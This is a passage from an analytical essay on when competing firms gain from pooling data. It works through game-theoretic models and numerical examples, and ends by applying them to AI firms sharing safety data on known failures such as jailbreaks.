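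This conflict arises when the best offer is between one and a half and three times as likely to be right as the second best. When the ratio is one and a half or lower, neither firm wants to switch. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz give an optimal rule for that case. The firms make different offers, and a lottery decides which firm gets the better one. When the ratio is three or higher, making the same offer is best for each firm and for the pair.

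An adapted version of the earlier rule covers all ratios above one and a half. Let *p* be the chance that the best offer based on the pooled data is right. If *v* is at most *p*/3, both firms always learn that offer. If *v* is higher, the stronger firm always learns it, and a random draw decides whether the weaker firm does.

Finding the optimal rule is a complicated optimisation problem, so Gradwohl and Tennenholtz compare their simple rule with the highest total that any mediator could achieve, even one that ignored the participation and obedience constraints. By Theorem 7, the rule secures at least 3/4 of that total under two conditions. The stronger firm must earn no more without sharing than it would if it had the pooled data and the weaker firm had only its own, and the two firms' no-sharing payoffs must add up to no more than *p*/2. Theorem 8 extends the 3/4 guarantee, under similar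 conditions, to markets that mix both kinds of customer group, by applying to each group the rule that suits it.

The 3/4 figure appears too high for part of this range. The proof works when the ratio is at least three, and also when the rule prescribes full pooling, where the firms get at least 4/5 of the best total. But for ratios between one and a half and three, the proof works only if the second-best offer is at most a third as likely as the best one, and it is actually at least a third as likely.

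A counterexample to the 3/4 guarantee is easy to build. Suppose there are very many small groups of customers, each divided 62 to 38 as above, and no product is popular in more than one group. B can tell the groups apart and A can't. Without sharing, B makes about 31 sales per 100 customers and A makes almost none, so we treat A's payoff as zero, as Gradwohl and Tennenholtz do in a similar example. B loses sales if A learns anything useful, so A learns nothing under the rule. Together the firms make about 31 sales out of a possible 50, or 62 per cent. By the same calculation, the rule can't do worse than 3/5 on any group in this range, so 3/5 is a safer figure than 3/4 for the overall guarantee.

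In this example, A could pay B to pool everything, which would raise their total from about 31 to 41.3. The total would not reach 50, because A would still rather copy B's offer than make the less popular one. A side payment for joining the pool satisfies the participation constraint but not the obedience constraint.

### Selling only some of the data

When firms use data to set prices, full pooling can lower their combined profit, and then no side payment can make both firms better off. In *Selling Data to a Competitor*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz place customers along a line between two firms, A and B, with no outside rival. A customer's position shows which firm's product suits them better. B has all the data and can offer each customer a personal price, while A has to post a single price for everyone whose position it doesn't know.

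Suppose customers are spread evenly along the line and the product is worth 40 to each of them. The inconvenience of buying from a firm at the far end reduces that value by 16, and by proportionally less if the firm is closer. The firms have no costs. The table applies the paper's formulas to these numbers and shows profits before A pays for any data, and customers' gains after price and inconvenience. All figures are averages per customer in the market.

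| Data that B sells to A | A's profit | B's profit | Firms' total | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 | 11 | 24 |
| All customers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| The half of customers nearer A | 4 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| One eighth of customers, chosen to harm nobody | 2.75 | 8.75 | 11.5 | 24.25 |

If B sells everything, both firms can offer personal prices to every customer, and they undercut each other. Customers gain, but the firms' combined profit falls from 11 to 8, so no payment between them could leave both better off. With other distributions of customers, selling everything can raise combined profit, but it never maximizes it.

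Selling only the data on A's half of the market doubles the firms' combined profit. A can then set personal prices for those customers, so its posted price applies only to B's half, where it wouldn't win anyone at any price. A therefore loses nothing by posting a very high price. But A's product was the only alternative for customers in B's half, so B can now charge them everything its own product is worth to them. Customers' average gain falls from 24 to 14, and those in B's half gain nothing.

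This outcome depends on which price A posts, and A has no reason to prefer one because its profit is the same whatever it posts. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz note that the same sale could also lead to lower posted prices and lower profits. They describe a different partial sale that raises both firms' profits whichever price A posts.

The sale in the last row covers only customers who are closer to A but buy from B because B's personal price beats A's posted price. It is also limited to those for whom A would gain more from a sale than B would lose. These customers switch to A, which is more convenient for them. A gains 0.75 and B loses 0.25, so any payment from A to B between those amounts leaves both firms better off. No customer is worse off, and no other sale that meets that condition gives the firms a higher combined gain.

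Left to themselves, the firms would sell the data on A's half. Customers are harmed through prices, so a log of product faults with no information about what people would pay should not harm them.

For data that do reveal it, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz suggest that B should be allowed to sell data only on customers who have agreed. If the customers closest to A refuse, the most profitable sale the firms can still make is the harmless one. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone in A's half to agree, which brings back the sale that leaves B's half with nothing. A customer in A's half who refused alone would face A's high posted price, so nobody there has a reason to refuse first.

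## Does a stronger outside rival always make pooling more attractive?

A stronger outside rival doesn't always make pooling more attractive. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that if A and B's combined data determine the right offer for every customer, C's arrival can't make a useful pool useless. It can still reduce what the pool is worth. If the combined data leave the right offer uncertain for some customers, C's arrival can make pooling worthwhile where it wasn't before, or make it no longer worthwhile where it was. They construct an example of each.

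### When the combined data settle every case

Their Theorem 9 covers two small firms with jointly complete data. If some pooling rule that meets the participation and obedience constraints raises the pair's combined profit without C, then some such rule also raises it with C. Each gain is relative to what the firms would earn in ordinary competition in the same market, so C changes the baseline as well as the profit from pooling.

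The proof is by contradiction. Suppose pooling helps without C, but no rule helps once C is in the market. Then a mediator that told each firm to do what it would have done anyway would be optimal. By Theorem 5, every optimal rule against C lets at least one small firm learn the right offer for every customer. So one of the firms, say B, must make the right offer to every customer without sharing.

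Without C, B still can't improve on always being right. A still shares every sale it makes with B, so it does best by being right as often as it can. Neither firm has a reason to change its behaviour, and the pair sells to every customer without pooling data. Pooling therefore could not have helped them without C, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The converse is false, because pooling can add sales when C is present even if it adds none when C is absent. In the two-digit market, suppose that of 100 customers, 60 are type 00, 20 are type 01, 20 are type 10 and none are type 11. At least one small firm makes each customer the right offer, so without C the pair already makes 100 sales and pooling can't add any. With C, the pair makes 60 sales without pooling and 66.7 with full pooling.

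Theorem 9 covers whether pooling helps, but not how much. C's presence lowers the pair's gain from full pooling by a third of a sale for each customer whom neither firm in the pair could serve alone, and raises it by a sixth of a sale for each customer whom just one of them could serve. So C increases the pair's total gain only if the second group of customers is more than twice as large as the first.

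In the first two-digit example, the second group had 40 customers and the first had 5, so C doubled the gain from pooling. But C can also reduce it. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of customer, each wanting a different product, arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. A sees only a customer's row, and B sees only the column. Alone, each firm can serve one type correctly in each row or column. They do best to choose different types, which leaves 80 that neither can serve. Without C, full pooling raises each firm's sales per 100 customers from 10 to 50. With C, it raises them from 5 to 33.3, so the gain falls from 40 sales to 28.3, although it is larger in proportion to what each firm sold alone. These figures are calculated from the model's assumptions, and they don't conflict with the theorem, because pooling helps in both markets.

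### When some customers remain uncertain

Without jointly complete data, even the weaker guarantee fails. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz state their two examples with ranges of probabilities. The numbers below meet their conditions, and the drinks and customer groups just make the examples easier to follow.

In the first example, A and B are online shops that can each show a customer one drink. Of every 100 customers, 50 are office workers who all want coffee. The other 50 are students, of whom 40 want tea and 10 want coffee. Only A can tell the two groups apart, and even with their combined data, neither shop can tell which students want coffee.

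Without sharing, A offers coffee to office workers and tea to students. B offers everyone coffee, since 60 customers in 100 want it. B is wrong about most students, but it happens to serve the 10 who want coffee, whom A gets wrong. If A shares its data, B switches to tea for students, as A does.

| Pair's sales | Without C: apart, then pooled | With C: apart, then pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 office workers | 50, then 50 | 33.3, then 33.3 |
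| 50 students | 50, then 40 | 25, then 26.7 |
| All 100 customers | 100, then 90 | 58.3, then 60 |

Without C, full pooling reduces the pair's profit per customer from 1.0 to 0.9, because nobody sells to the students who want coffee. With C, full pooling raises the pair's profit from 0.583 to 0.600. The pair still gives up the coffee drinkers, but it would have won only half of those sales without pooling. It also wins more of the tea drinkers from C when both firms offer tea than when only one does.

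As it stands, A would refuse to pool in either market. With C in the market, A makes 36.7 sales without pooling and would make 30 with full pooling. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz deal with this by adding a second, identical set of customers for whom B has the information and A doesn't. With C in the market, A and B then each make 58.3 sales across the 200 customers without pooling and 60 with full pooling, so both will join.

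The second example has three groups of 100 customers each. Office workers all want coffee and athletes all want juice. Of the students, 50 want coffee, 30 want tea and 20 want juice. Firm A recognises office workers but can't tell athletes from students, while Firm B recognises athletes but can't tell office workers from students.

When a customer could be either an athlete or a student, A offers juice, because 120 of those 200 customers want it. B similarly offers coffee to anyone who could be an office worker or a student. So without sharing, students get one offer of juice and one of coffee.

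| Pair's sales | Without C: apart, then pooled | With C: apart, then pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 office workers | 100, then 100 | 66.7, then 66.7 |
| 100 athletes | 100, then 100 | 66.7, then 66.7 |
| 100 students | 70, then 80 | 35, then 33.3 |
| All 300 customers | 270, then 280 | 168.3, then 166.7 |

Without C, full pooling lets the shops offer students tea, which more of them want, instead of juice. The pair's profit per customer rises from 0.900 to 0.933. With C, both shops offer students coffee once they can recognise them, and the pair's profit falls from 0.561 to 0.556. If a second set of customers again reverses the shops' roles, each shop bears half this loss, so neither has a reason to pool everything.

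A more selective mediator can't make pooling worthwhile. The pair would do best if one shop offered the students coffee and the other tea, but the shop told to make the less popular offer would ignore the advice, as with the earlier group divided 62 to 38. The best remaining combination for the students is coffee and juice, which they already get without sharing.

### Why better-informed firms crowd together

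In these examples, pooling changes the pair's total only through the students, the uncertain group. Once both firms recognise that group, they can crowd by both offering the most likely product, or cover two products by offering different ones.

In the second example, with C in the market, suppose B offers the students coffee. A makes 15 sales to them if it offers tea and 16.7 if it offers coffee, so it offers coffee. A gains 1.7 sales by doing so, and B loses 8.3. Before pooling, A couldn't distinguish students from athletes, so it offered the students juice.

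The firms' choice depends on how much more likely the best product is than the second best. Without C, a firm gets half the sales of the best product if it copies the other's offer, or all the sales of the second-best product if it offers that instead. It therefore copies if the best product is more than twice as likely as the second best. C lowers this cut-off to the one and a half given earlier, because a firm gives up relatively less by copying when C already takes half of any sale it could make alone.

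When C is absent, the pair always does better by covering two products. The table shows this result alongside the earlier cut-offs for a market with C.

| How many times likelier the best product is | Without C: firms choose | Without C: best for the pair | With C: firms choose | With C: best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 | Cover | Cover | Cover | Cover |
| 1.5 to 2 | Cover | Cover | Crowd | Cover |
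| 2 to 3 | Crowd | Cover | Crowd | Cover |
| More than 3 | Crowd | Cover | Crowd | Crowd |

The first example belongs in the bottom row, since students are four times as likely to want tea as coffee. In that row, C's arrival removes the conflict between each firm's interest and the pair's. The second example, in which coffee is 1.67 times as likely as tea, belongs in the row for 1.5 to 2, where C's arrival creates the conflict.

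*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) also shows crowding, in a separate model of competing prediction services. In one example, there are three equally informed providers, and 60 per cent of users need one answer while 40 per cent need the other. If the providers can't tell users apart, two give the first answer and one gives the second, so every user can find a provider who is right. Better data then let the providers distinguish two equal-sized groups of users. In one group 60 per cent need the same answer, and in the other 80 per cent do. All three providers now give the second group its likelier answer, so a tenth of all users can't get the right answer from any provider, even though each provider could now be more accurate on its own.

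This supports the idea that better data can make firms behave alike, but not that the firms lose money as a result. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, users still choose a provider when none gives them the right answer, so crowding hurts users but doesn't change the providers' combined market share.

They also prove that crowding becomes less common as the number of equally informed providers grows. With *m* providers and two possible answers, everyone gives the likelier answer only if the other has less than a 1/*m* chance of being right. In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's market, C makes crowding more common. If a group is divided between two products, A and B crowd when the chance that a customer wants the less popular one is below 1/3 without C and below 2/5 with C. If C were replaced by a third firm that knew only what A and B know together, all three would crowd only when that chance was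 below 1/4. Such a firm may offer the popular product and leave the other to A or B, whereas C already serves the customers who want the less popular product. A bigger competitor's effect on crowding therefore depends on whether it knows more than the pool or just as much.

### How large and how common are the reversals?

The reversals in the two examples are small. With C in the market, full pooling raises the pair's profit by 3 per cent in the first example and lowers it by 1 per cent in the second. Without C, pooling lowers their profit by 10 per cent in the first example and raises it by 4 per cent in the second.

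The effect is larger if 31 of the 50 students in the first example want tea and 19 want coffee. Without C, full pooling does no harm, because the shops still make different offers to students and sell to all of them. With C, both shops offer tea, and the pair's sales per 100 customers fall from 58.3 to 54, a loss of 7 per cent. Within a group that both firms recognise, crowding can reduce the pair's earnings by at most a fifth below what it could earn against C, and by at most a third without C.

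Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's examples prove that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen. Pooling can hurt the pair this way only if the firms' ignorance had led them to make usefully different offers. In the second example, A's mistake about the students happened to lead it to sell juice. If the mistake had led A to offer something no student wanted, pooling would have helped even with C in the market.

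The closest evidence comes from experiments with prediction software. In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) use the same rule for how customers choose, but include no all-knowing rival. They train each firm's software to win as many users as it can from the others. On real datasets, firms usually target different users, which generally increases the number of users who get a correct prediction from at least one firm.

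But better data can weaken this effect. In one test with two firms, at least one firm was right about every user when the software used only two facts about each person. When it used all the available facts, at least one firm was right about only 84 per cent of users. Users in this model choose a firm only if it is right about them, so the two firms' combined market share fell by 16 percentage points, which is more than the loss in Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's first example. Einav and Rosenfeld gave both firms the better data from the start, so the test doesn't measure the effect of one firm sharing with another. It also doesn't measure how often a rival like C would reverse the case for pooling.

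### A rival that is right only some of the time

In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's results, C is either absent or knows what every customer wants. A real competitor with more data is between these extremes, and neither Theorem 9 nor the two examples cover what happens as its data grow. Colin-Mourre and colleagues let the attractiveness of outside firms vary continuously, but in their model firms compete on overall quality and none has to choose which customers to serve.

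Extending the two examples gives some idea of the answer. Suppose that C makes the right offer to the same fixed share of customers whatever they want, and that A and B can't tell which customers C will get right. The table shows how full pooling then changes the pair's sales.

| Share of customers C gets right | First example, per 100 customers | Second example, per 300 customers |
|---|---|---|
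| 0% | −10.0 | +10.0 |
| 50% | −4.2 | +7.5 |
| 70% | −1.8 | +6.5 |
| 80% | −0.7 | −5.3 |
| 90% | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| 100% | +1.7 | −1.7 |

In the first example, pooling gradually becomes more attractive as C improves, but A and B don't gain from it until C judges 86 per cent of customers correctly. A competitor with much more data than A and B could still be too weak to give them a reason to pool.

In the second example, one shop is willing to offer the students tea as long as C is right for less than 75 per cent of customers. Above that level, both shops offer coffee, and the effect of pooling changes abruptly from a gain of about 6 sales to a loss of about 6. The loss then shrinks as C improves, because the second offer of coffee takes more sales from C. Pooling is least attractive when C is just strong enough to make both shops offer coffee, so it can do more harm than Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's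 example, with its all-knowing rival, suggests.

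## What changes when firms compete on output, price or quality?

In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's market, a firm uses data to learn which product a customer wants, and its only decision is which product to offer. In other models, data lower a firm's costs or improve its product for every customer, and firms respond by changing how much they sell or what they charge. These responses may change whether a firm with more data (B) will pool with a firm that has less (A), and how any firm outside the pool (C) affects that choice.

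### Full pooling when data cut costs

Tsoy and Konstantinov use the example of taxi companies that learn from past trips how to schedule their drivers. They write a firm's cost per unit as *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the number of records it can use and *a* is what the unit would cost with perfect predictions. The exponent β is at most 1, and a lower value means a harder learning task. Halving the avoidable part of the cost, *b*/*n*^β, takes twice as much data if β is 1 and four times as much if β is 1/2.

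In the main version, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total output rises. Substitutability, γ, is 1 when customers see no difference between the products and 0 when the products don't compete. Two firms pool everything only if both expect to profit. For B, the condition simplifies to

2 × (fall in B's unit cost) > γ × (fall in A's unit cost).

The more substitutable the firms' products are, the more A's lower costs hurt B. Pooling gives both firms the same data. A starts with less, so its costs always fall further than B's. If β is 1, A's costs fall (*n*_B/*n*_A)² times as far as B's.

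At a substitutability of 0.8, B gains from pooling only if A's costs fall by less than 2.5 times as much as B's. B must therefore hold less than 1.58 times as much data as A, so A must hold more than 38.7 per cent of their joint data. If B has 300 records and A has 100, A's costs fall by nine times as much as B's, and B will refuse to pool unless substitutability is below 0.22.

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the share A needs rises with substitutability and falls when the learning task is harder. It is also higher when firms compete on price, which is usually fiercer than competition on output. At a substitutability of 0.8, this cut-off is 43.4 per cent under price competition and 36.9 per cent under output competition with β at 1/2. The cut-off stays the same in a variant where the firms' data describe somewhat different customers. Each record is then less useful to the other firm, but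 both firms' benefits shrink in the same proportion.

They also show that when the two firms' costs are close enough, full pooling under output competition raises the total benefit to firms and customers. B may therefore refuse a deal that would raise that total.

### Adding a firm outside the pool

Tsoy and Konstantinov don't analyse how a third firm that keeps its data to itself affects this cut-off, but the answer follows from their formula for output in a market of any size. In a two-firm market, B's output rises with γ*c*_A − 2*c*_B, where *c* is unit cost. Once C is in the market, it rises with γ(*c*_A + *c*_C) − (2 + γ)*c*_B. Pooling by A and B doesn't change *c*_C, so that term cancels when B compares its output before and after. B's condition becomes

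(2 + γ) × (fall in B's unit cost) > γ × (fall in A's unit cost).

At a substitutability of 0.8, B will now accept A's costs falling up to 3.5 times as far as its own, and A needs only 34.8 per cent of the joint data. When B's costs fall, B sells more and its competitors, now including C, cut back, which limits the fall in price. Each further outside firm adds 1 to the ratio B will accept.

| Firms outside the pool | A's cost reduction, as a multiple of B's, must be below | B's data, as a multiple of A's, must be below | A's share of the joint data must be above |
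|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 38.7% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.87 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.12 | 32.0% |
| 7 | 9.5 | 3.08 | 24.5% |

With 300 records, B would pool everything with A only if at least seven other firms stayed outside. Under price competition, one outside firm also lowers the cut-off from 43.4 to 38.2 per cent.

As long as every firm still sells something, the amount of data C holds doesn't change B's decision, but it does change how much B gains. When C has more data, A and B sell less, so the same cost reduction is worth less to them. In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's setting, the case for pooling did depend on C, specifically on how often C was right.

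C's data become relevant if demand takes another form. In an appendix, Tsoy and Konstantinov suppose that customers spend a fixed budget on the product and don't care who makes it. With only A and B in the market, B never gains from full pooling, because each firm then earns a quarter of the budget as profit, which is less than B earned before. Their combined profit also falls, so A couldn't compensate B and still gain.

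Adding C to this version makes full pooling possible again. B gains if A's cost reduction is less than (1 + *c*_C/*c*_pool) times B's own, where *c*_pool is the unit cost that A and B reach by pooling. A data-rich C has low costs, which lowers this limit. B is therefore more willing to pool when C is in the market, but less so the more data C has. This too is a calculation from the model's assumptions rather than a published theorem.

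### Sharing only part of the data

B may refuse full pooling but accept a smaller exchange. Tsoy and Konstantinov let each firm offer any fraction of its data and assume that the firms agree on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. They solve this for firms that compete on output, using an approximation that works when the costs that data can save are small compared with the value of the good.

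In the solution, A always gives B all its records. When A has 100 records and B has 300, with substitutability at 0.8 and β at 1, A gets about 14 records in return for its 100. A still gains more from the exchange, because 14 more records matter a good deal to a firm with 100, while 100 more make little difference to a firm with 300. A's costs fall 1.45 times as far as B's, and its profit rises about two and a half times as much.

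The number of records B shares falls quickly as its lead grows. If B had 1,000 records, A would still share all 100 of its own and get about one in return. If B had 10,000, A would get almost nothing. B shares more when the firms compete less. If B had 300 records and substitutability were 0.2, B would give A 73 records.

An outside firm makes B slightly more generous as well. With C in the market, A's share rises from 14 records to about 19. To the same approximation, the amount of data C has again makes no difference.

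### Competing on quality

In Colin-Mourre and colleagues' model, prices are fixed and firms compete on precision. Each firm attracts customers in proportion to its appeal, which is its precision raised to a power *r*. A higher *r* makes customers respond more strongly to differences in precision. Outside firms have a fixed total appeal.

They prove that if no member of a pool ends up with all the data, some other arrangement would make every member better off. To see why, suppose all members become more precise by the same percentage. None loses customers to another member, and each makes a sale on more of its visits. The members can keep improving together until one of them has all the data.

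At that point they reach the equal-gain contract described earlier, which keeps the ratio between their precisions unchanged. If precision is *n*/(*n* + 100), B starts at 0.75 with 300 records and A at 0.50 with 100. With all 400 records, B reaches 0.80. To keep the ratio the same, A has to reach 0.533, which takes 114 records. A therefore gives 100 records and gets about 14, almost the same as in the bargaining model.

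The two approaches stay close as B's lead grows. The table shows how many records A gets in return for its 100.

| B's records | Bargaining with substitutability 0.8 | Equal-gain contract |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 | 29 |
| 300 | 14 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The figures are similar because extra data are worth little to a firm that already has a lot. A's records barely help B, so B gives very few of its own in return. But at a substitutability of 0.2, bargaining gives A 73 of B's 300 records, while the equal-gain contract still gives it 14. The contract depends only on how precision grows with data, so firms can use it without agreeing on how customers will respond.

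The contract gets the firm with more data to share by limiting what the other firm learns, as Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's randomised rule does, but under the contract both firms gain. This helps firms of similar size, but if a dominant firm joined on these terms, a small member would learn almost nothing from it. If safety data behave like the data in these models, the small firm's customers would be hardly any safer.

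### Outside firms and the gains from quality

The equal-gain contract is worth more when outside firms start with a larger share of the market. With 300 and 100 records, *r* at 1 and no outside firms, B gets 60 per cent of customers and A gets 40 per cent, with or without the contract. Under the contract, each sells 6.7 per cent more because its offers are more precise. If outside firms start with half the market, A and B also win customers from them, and the gain rises to 10.1 per cent. It approaches 13.8 per cent as the outside firms' initial share approaches the whole market.

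These are percentages of shrinking totals. Per 100 customers who enter the market, B gains 3.0 sales with no outside firms and 2.3 when outside firms start with half the market. Strong outside firms therefore increase the percentage gain from the contract but reduce the number of sales gained.

Outside firms can also make B willing to share everything. Without them, full pooling would cut B's sales from 45 to 40 per 100 customers. By the same formula, B gains from full pooling once outside firms start with more than about 51 per cent of the market. If customers judge outside firms by precision too, a single one can't reach that share even if it is always right, but two such firms can. B would still prefer the equal-gain contract. Unlike in the output model, C's data matter here, because a more precise C holds more customers for the pool to win.

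Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They trained prediction software on different numbers of bookings and measured how often it picked the kind of hotel the customer had booked. They then divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms and calculated how much the contract would raise profits. The gains ranged from 8 per cent, for two unequal firms with an easy prediction task, to 68 per cent, for many similar firms with a hard one.

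The test measured precision, but it calculated profits from the model's formula for market share. It also left out the situations that matter most here, since it included no outside firms and the largest firm never held more than 62.5 per cent of the data. In the most unequal two-firm case, one firm had 12,500 bookings and the other 7,500.

### Which firms end up in the pool?

With more than two firms, there is also the question of which ones join the pool. Tsoy and Konstantinov consider a treaty that any firm can sign. Firms that sign share all their data with one another, and the rest keep theirs to themselves. When firms compete on output, a firm always gains by joining a pool that has more data than it does. So if one firm signs, every firm with less data signs too, and any firms that stay out are the ones with the most data.

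Suppose A and a similar firm, D, have 100 records each, and C has more. With substitutability at 0.8 and β at 1, A and D sign. C joins them only if it has fewer than about 265 records. In this version, C chooses to be an outside rival because it has more data.

The result is different if firms can turn others away. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe an arrangement in which the firm with the most data pools with as many of the next-largest holders as suits it, and the remaining firms pool among themselves. No group can then be sure of doing better by breaking away. In another version, firms take turns proposing pools, starting with the one with the most data. In simulations with three to five firms, the average pool was smaller when the firms' products were closer substitutes and when the learning task was easier.

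The threat of exclusion can also keep firms in a data pool. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* deals with demand forecasts rather than product data. In its model, firms may keep sharing without any privacy protection if those that opt out lose access to the pooled forecast.

Tang and colleagues' stable exchanges, described earlier, are those no group of firms would want to leave. A group leaves only if every member would gain market share, assuming the firms left behind pool all their data.

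Such an exchange always exists when customers all choose the most accurate firm. The proof uses groups of firms that can tie for first place in accuracy and that the remaining firms can't beat even by pooling their data. From these, it selects a group that gives each member the largest share.

In the opening example, C knows 100 failures, more than A and B's combined 80, so it would win the whole market alone and has no reason to pool. If C knew only 70, A and B could pool their data, shut C out and split the market equally. C could also pool with A and shut out B. Either pair would be stable. Under this kind of demand, a data-rich firm has a reason to pool with a poorer one only when the others could beat it by pooling.

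Stability can disappear when customers respond gradually. For example, suppose three firms have 100 records each, and each firm's market share is proportional to the number of records it can use.

| Arrangement | A's share | B's share | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pool | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A and B pool without D | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| D gives A everything, and A stops sharing with B | 50% | 25% | 25% |
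| B and D pool without A | 20% | 40% | 40% |

In each row after the first, both firms that make the new deal do better than in the row above. In the third row, D gains even though it receives no data, because B has lost access to A's records. The fourth row is the same as the second with the roles changed, so the cycle can start again. No other arrangement of these three firms' data is stable either.

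Tang and colleagues prove a more general version for three or more identical firms, assuming that a firm's accuracy depends only on the data it gets from others. They also find that if there are many such firms and market shares are proportional to accuracy, a group that leaves full pooling can raise each member's share by about 21 per cent. Under every other arrangement, some group can gain at least that much, so full pooling is the hardest to break up.

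The cycle requires firms to lose access to data they have already received. In practice, B would probably keep its copy of A's old records. The result therefore applies better to a pool in which firms regularly exchange new records than to one in which they exchange data only once.

A stable arrangement exists again if the firms in each group divide their market revenue equally. A firm with a large share then has less reason to accept a lopsided deal, because it would have to split the proceeds with its new partner. To build the arrangement, Tang and colleagues first pick the group with the highest revenue per member, assuming that everyone else pools. They then set that group aside and repeat the process with the remaining firms.

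Suppose again that market shares are proportional to usable records. A data-rich firm, C, then pools with a smaller firm only while its lead is modest. If C has 300 records and A and B have 100 each, C gets 43 per cent of the market by staying alone while A and B pool. If it pools with A and leaves B out, C and A get 44 per cent each, so C pools with A. With 400 records, C would get 50 per cent alone and 45 per cent with A, so it would stay out and A and B would pool without it.

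Revenue sharing would be hard to arrange between real competitors. Firms that split their revenue equally have less reason to compete for each other's customers, and competition authorities would probably object. The model has no prices, so it can't show what customers would lose.

### When higher output lowers revenue

These models all concern what firms gain from one another or from outsiders, but pooling can also change how much money there is to compete for. In *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, Tong and Manea (2026) study identical firms whose machines produce data as they work, with robots as the main example. Data from the first period make the machines more productive in the second. The firms decide at the start whether to pool their data. If they do, they all produce more in the second period, and the price falls.

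In the simplest case, the number of machines is fixed, and pooling is profitable only if the industry's total revenue rises with its output. This happens when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in price raises the quantity sold by more than 1 per cent.

Suppose two firms have ten robots each. A robot makes two units a day if each firm learns only from its own data and three if they pool, so pooling raises total output from 40 to 60. If the price is 120 minus total output, revenue rises from 3,200 to 3,600 and both firms gain. If the price is 90 minus total output, revenue falls from 2,000 to 1,800, so neither firm wants to share, even though the technology is just as good.

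Tong and Manea then let firms choose how many machines to buy and vary the number of competitors. This version has no simple formula, so they solve it numerically for three kinds of demand. As the number of competitors grows, the gain from pooling rises slightly where demand is elastic but shrinks in a maturing market, where each extra unit lowers the price more sharply than the last. In a market that can't absorb much more output, pooling reduces profits however many firms there are.

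Pooling also affects how much data firms produce. In the elastic and maturing markets, firms that pool buy slightly fewer machines at the start, because each can rely on data from the others' machines. A pool may therefore start with less data than its members would have produced separately.

Tong and Manea leave unequal firms to future work and don't include an outside rival, but one is easy to add to their simplest version. Suppose the price is 110 minus total output. With only the two firms in the market, pooling raises their revenue from 2,800 to 3,000. If an outside firm also makes 20 units a day whatever the others do, pooling lowers the two firms' revenue from 2,000 to 1,800. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's market, C made pooling more attractive because it cut its output when the pool's costs fell. An outside firm that doesn't cut its output reduces what the pool can earn from producing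 more, and the reduction is larger the more the outside firm's own data help it produce.

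## Does safety data fit models built for commercial data?

In the models so far, firms use data to win sales or cut costs. To apply Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's market to safety, we can treat a customer's type as a kind of request and the right offer as a response that is both safe and useful. An assistant makes the wrong offer if it answers a question about a refund with false legal advice or refuses to answer. A has logged which responses go wrong for some kinds of request, B has logged the same for others, and C has already worked out most of what A and B know.

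The commercial model fits ordinary customers fairly well, although they often can't tell in advance which firm will respond safely, but it fits attackers badly. In the model, firms that make the same right offer split a single sale. But when firms A and B both block an attack, each avoids its whole loss, so B's improvement takes nothing from A. Unlike customers, attackers also leave the firms that respond correctly and look for one that doesn't.

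Suppose 90 people want to use the same jailbreak and divide evenly among the firms whose models are still vulnerable to it. If A has fixed the fault and B and C haven't, B and C have 45 incidents each. If A then tells B, and B fixes it, all 90 people go to C. A loses nothing by telling B, but the total number of incidents doesn't fall until the last firm has fixed the fault. If C had already fixed it, telling B would have prevented all 90 incidents.

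In the commercial model, customers gained nothing from pooling by A and B, because C already knew enough to serve them all. With safety data, C's knowledge makes pooling by A and B effective. This inference rests on the extreme assumption that every attacker tries every firm, when some would give up sooner.

Attackers also invent new methods, so two firms' combined logs are unlikely to be enough to determine the right response to every request. The theorems for jointly complete data can therefore apply, at most, to known failures.

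### Accidents that hurt every firm

In a commercial model, A may gain a sale when B fails a customer. But a serious accident at B could hurt A, because customers may lose trust in all AI assistants or regulators may impose costly rules on every developer. The accident may also harm everyone directly.

Suppose firms A and B have 400 customers each, and A knows how to prevent an accident at B. If the accident happens, 60 of B's customers will switch to a competitor, and a tenth of every other firm's customers will stop using AI assistants. When C is also in the market, with 1,600 customers, the 60 who leave B split between A and C in proportion to size.

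| | Customers gained from B | Customers lost to distrust | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without C | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| A, with C | 12 | 40 | −28 |
| C | 48 | 160 | −112 |

Without C, A does better by keeping quiet. With C, most of the customers who leave B go to C, while A's loss from distrust stays the same, so A does better by warning B. A would warn B only if the accident drove away more than 15 per cent of A's own customers without C, or more than 3 per cent with C.

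C loses the most customers, so it also has a reason to warn B. In the commercial models, the firm with the most data is usually the most reluctant to share. If that firm also has the most customers and distrust spreads evenly, it may be the most eager to share records that prevent shared accidents. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any customers B wins from A by becoming safer.

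Firms that face a shared danger may still compete. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more when its own technology improves and less when its competitor's does.

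When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. These theorems concern the speed of development, not data sharing, but they suggest that a shared danger changes what firms do only if it is large compared with the gains from competition.

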